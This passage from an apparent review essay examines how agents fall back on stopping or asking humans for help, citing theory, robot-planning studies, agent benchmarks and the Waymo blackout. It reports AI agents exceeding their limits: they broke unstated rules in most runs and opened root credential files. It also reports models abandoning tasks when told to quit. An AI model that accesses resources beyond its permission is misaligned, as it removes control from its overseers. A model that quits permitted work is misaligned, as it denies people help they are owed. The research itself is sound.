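*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) takes another approach, finding where a model first reaches the correct answer and tracking what happens to that answer afterwards. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined cases where models abandoned a correct answer, and judged that 67.5% involved genuine reconsideration. Random slips are therefore a less likely explanation for most of these cases, but the finding doesn't establish why the models changed their answers.

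Effort settings alone don't control reasoning length precisely enough for these tests. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the setting barely affected reasoning length on arithmetic and only modestly affected it on other tasks. Experimenters therefore need to measure how much a model actually reasons and repeat each task many times at each length.

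## Stopping and asking for help as defaults

A designer can give an agent a fallback, an action reserved for when it doubts its routine, such as stopping, slowing down or asking a person. The delivery robot at the locked gate, for example, could phone its supervisor. An agent with a fallback still has to notice that something is wrong, but it doesn't have to work out what to do about it.

A fallback is itself a default, so it depends on assumptions too. Stopping works only if the robot can safely stay where it is, which it can on a lawn but not on a tram line. Slowing down works only if the danger shrinks with speed, as it does around pedestrians but not over a trench hidden under paving. Asking works only if someone can answer in time, knows enough to answer correctly and will think about the question. The robot also needs some sign that something may be wrong before it uses any of these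 fallbacks, so if it detects nothing odd about the paving, it won't stop, slow down or ask.

### What the theory guarantees

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent considers many models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then picks the policy whose worst predicted result across these models is best. It tends to ask the mentor when it estimates that the mentor would do much better, and always asks when its own worst predicted result is zero.

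Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking falls towards zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody has described that event to it. Suppose the event is a collision. One of the agent's models matches the true world until a collision happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, this model and the true one fit every observation equally well. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model in its set, so any action that causes a collision has a worst case of zero, and the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor.

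The probability that the agent never causes the event is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is the initial probability of the zero-reward model divided by w. Suppose w is 0.01 and c is 0.1. With β at 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999. A hidden trench could require even more pessimism, because the robot would have to take seriously a model in which the path is deadly on this one morning and no other. The proof also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. Computing the agent's beliefs is generally intractable, and the proof doesn't show how long it takes before questions become rare.

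*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. In its model, each decision carries some chance of an irreparable disaster, and the agent learns what is safe only from the mentor. The paper assumes that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one.

Even so, in the worst case, an agent that asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a disaster that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into so many kinds, each with its own safe action, that the agent never learns what is safe in most of them. It then has to guess, and small risks add up over thousands of decisions.

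The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm in which the agent usually follows its best guess about the mentor's policy. The agent asks the mentor for help occasionally at random, and whenever the situation is too different from all those in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. As the number of decisions grows, the total extra risk and the share of decisions the agent asks about both approach zero.

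That share may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, its upper bound shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many decisions when n is 1, about 1,000 times as many when n is 2, and more than 4 trillion times as many when n is 10. A real agent might need to ask less often than the bound allows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to worlds where actions have lasting effects.

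The assumption about similar situations fails for the trench if the robot judges similarity by its camera. The image is almost the same as yesterday's, so the robot doesn't ask for help, even though yesterday's action is no longer safe.

### Turning confidence into a decision to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. If someone tells such a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which one to use.

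The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks one by letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. These scores can be badly wrong, so the system uses conformal prediction, a statistical method based on cases where the right answer is known, to set its threshold for asking for help.

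Suppose the designer has 400 such calibration cases and wants the robot to keep the right option in at least 85% of new ones. The designer lists the scores the model gave the right options, from highest to lowest, and takes the 341st as the threshold. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would act if its top two options scored 0.85 and 0.10, but ask if they scored 0.55 and 0.30.

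This works because the right option's score in a new case is equally likely to land at any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, if the new case comes from the same distribution as the other 400. So it lands in the first 341 places about 85% of the time. The argument holds even if the model's scores are poor, but a robot with poor scores has to ask for help more often. On a set of kitchen tasks, the robot asked 67% of the time with Google's PaLM-2L, and would have asked 86% of the time with GPT-3.5.

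In another test, Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. They set a target of 75% success, and the robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it always took its top option without asking. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot doing ordinary work might ask less.

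The guarantee fails when new cases don't resemble the calibration cases. If the delivery robot's designer calibrates it only on mornings with sound paving, the model may give the garden route a score of 0.98 on the morning of the trench, and the robot will drive on without asking. The guarantee also applies only on average, so if the gate is locked on 1% of mornings, the robot could choose wrongly on every one of those mornings and still meet an 85% target.

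### When language-model agents ask or stop

Language-model agents often guess when they should ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks. Each task has three to five gaps or contradictions, most of which an agent would discover only as it worked. Four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given full information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for what was missing.

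The test is strict, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best, asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it caught each gap independently at that rate, it would catch all the gaps in a four-gap task in only 14% of attempts. But GPT-5.3-Codex asked questions about only 14% of the gaps, so the strictness of the test doesn't fully explain the low scores.

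Agents seem to ask for help mainly when they get stuck. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks, both with complete instructions and with part of them missing or ambiguous. The agents asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9% when a constraint was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files. Without the constraint, they finished the work about as often as with complete instructions, but broke the unstated rule in 95% of runs. An agent can carry on without knowing about a rule, but it soon gets stuck if it has no goal.

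No agent can ask about every rule that might exist, but some actions should still raise doubts. In one task, all three runs without the constraint opened a file of root credentials, which normally give full control of an account. The agents used about 138,000 tokens per run without the constraint and 107,000 with complete instructions, so they weren't using less computation overall when the constraint was missing.

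An agent can also ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld part of the instructions and supplied it at different points in the task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the missing goal a tenth of the way through had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. Learning which data to use helped until about halfway.

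When agents could choose whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50% of the way through, which is too late to get most of the benefit of clarifying a goal.

An agent can also abandon a task instead of asking. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 models in 144 simulated situations where a careless action could do harm. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them when they must quit, for example if they couldn't rule out negative consequences, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. With these stricter instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the time, GPT-5 quit 12% of the time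 and Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

The small loss of helpfulness is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the models had scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, and the researchers chose the situations for their risks. The test doesn't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon a safe task.

### Many cars asking at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo reported that 829 of its cars had operated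 in the affected area during the outage, and that a car that has asked for help waits until someone answers.

City officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. People had to move more than 60 cars by hand, and fire engines and buses got stuck behind some of them. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

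The cars' routine for dark signals evidently worked at thousands of junctions. Their fallback was to ask a person for help, and staffing for the average number of requests works only if cars run into trouble at different times. In the power cut, many asked at once. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each ask once in 100 hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. One person can handle the resulting 10 requests an hour. If one event makes each vehicle ask six times an hour, answering all 6,000 requests would take 100 people. Five people could answer only 300 an hour, so each car would get an answer about once every 3 hours and 20 minutes and would stand still for nearly all of that time.

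An event that makes agents stop and ask for help can also cut off or delay that help. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transport authority (SFCTA), reports that the surge of requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews.

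Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings called for rules requiring backup remote staff (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). That would shorten the queue, but companies would have to pay staff they seldom need.

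Waymo instead began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. The change makes the cars rely more on their default, which is reasonable if the default handles these junctions well, but it helps only with power cuts. In November 2026, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and Waymo paused its San Francisco service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

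A designer could also make the wait safer. A car that pulled over before asking for help would delay its passenger just as long, but it would be less likely to block a fire engine. This assumes the car can find a free space by the kerb, which could be hard in a traffic jam.

### The person who answers

Needless questions take up people's attention. In *LHAW* (2026), a test with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the runs where it asked anything. Li, Wu and Meng found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) that, with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help.

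Training can teach agents to ask more useful questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask for information that affects the task and that the user can provide. On incomplete programming tasks, the model matched the success rate achieved with GPT-5's questions while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask better questions, and its improvement carried over between programming and database tasks.

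Too many harmless requests could also lead people to approve them by habit. In the water-jar experiments, long practice with one method made people more likely to fail the problem it couldn't solve. Approving requests is a different task, but a supervisor who has just approved forty requests in a row may also stop checking. Ren and colleagues' guarantee assumes the person answers faithfully, so it wouldn't hold for a supervisor who approves requests without checking them.

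People can also give the wrong answer to an important request for help. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that, according to the US transport safety board, a remote worker told a Waymo car to pass a school bus that had stopped with its warning lights flashing.

Asking more often can therefore make an agent less safe. Suppose a robot asks about 80 of every 100 dangerous cases, and its supervisor correctly refuses 90% of those requests. Together they prevent 72 accidents. A more sensitive robot asks about 95 of the 100, but it also sends so many harmless requests that the supervisor refuses only 60% of the dangerous ones, so together they prevent only 57 accidents. A company could measure this effect by occasionally sending its staff a made-up request that they should refuse. It could then adjust how readily the robot asks, based on how many dangerous cases the robot and supervisor catch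 together.
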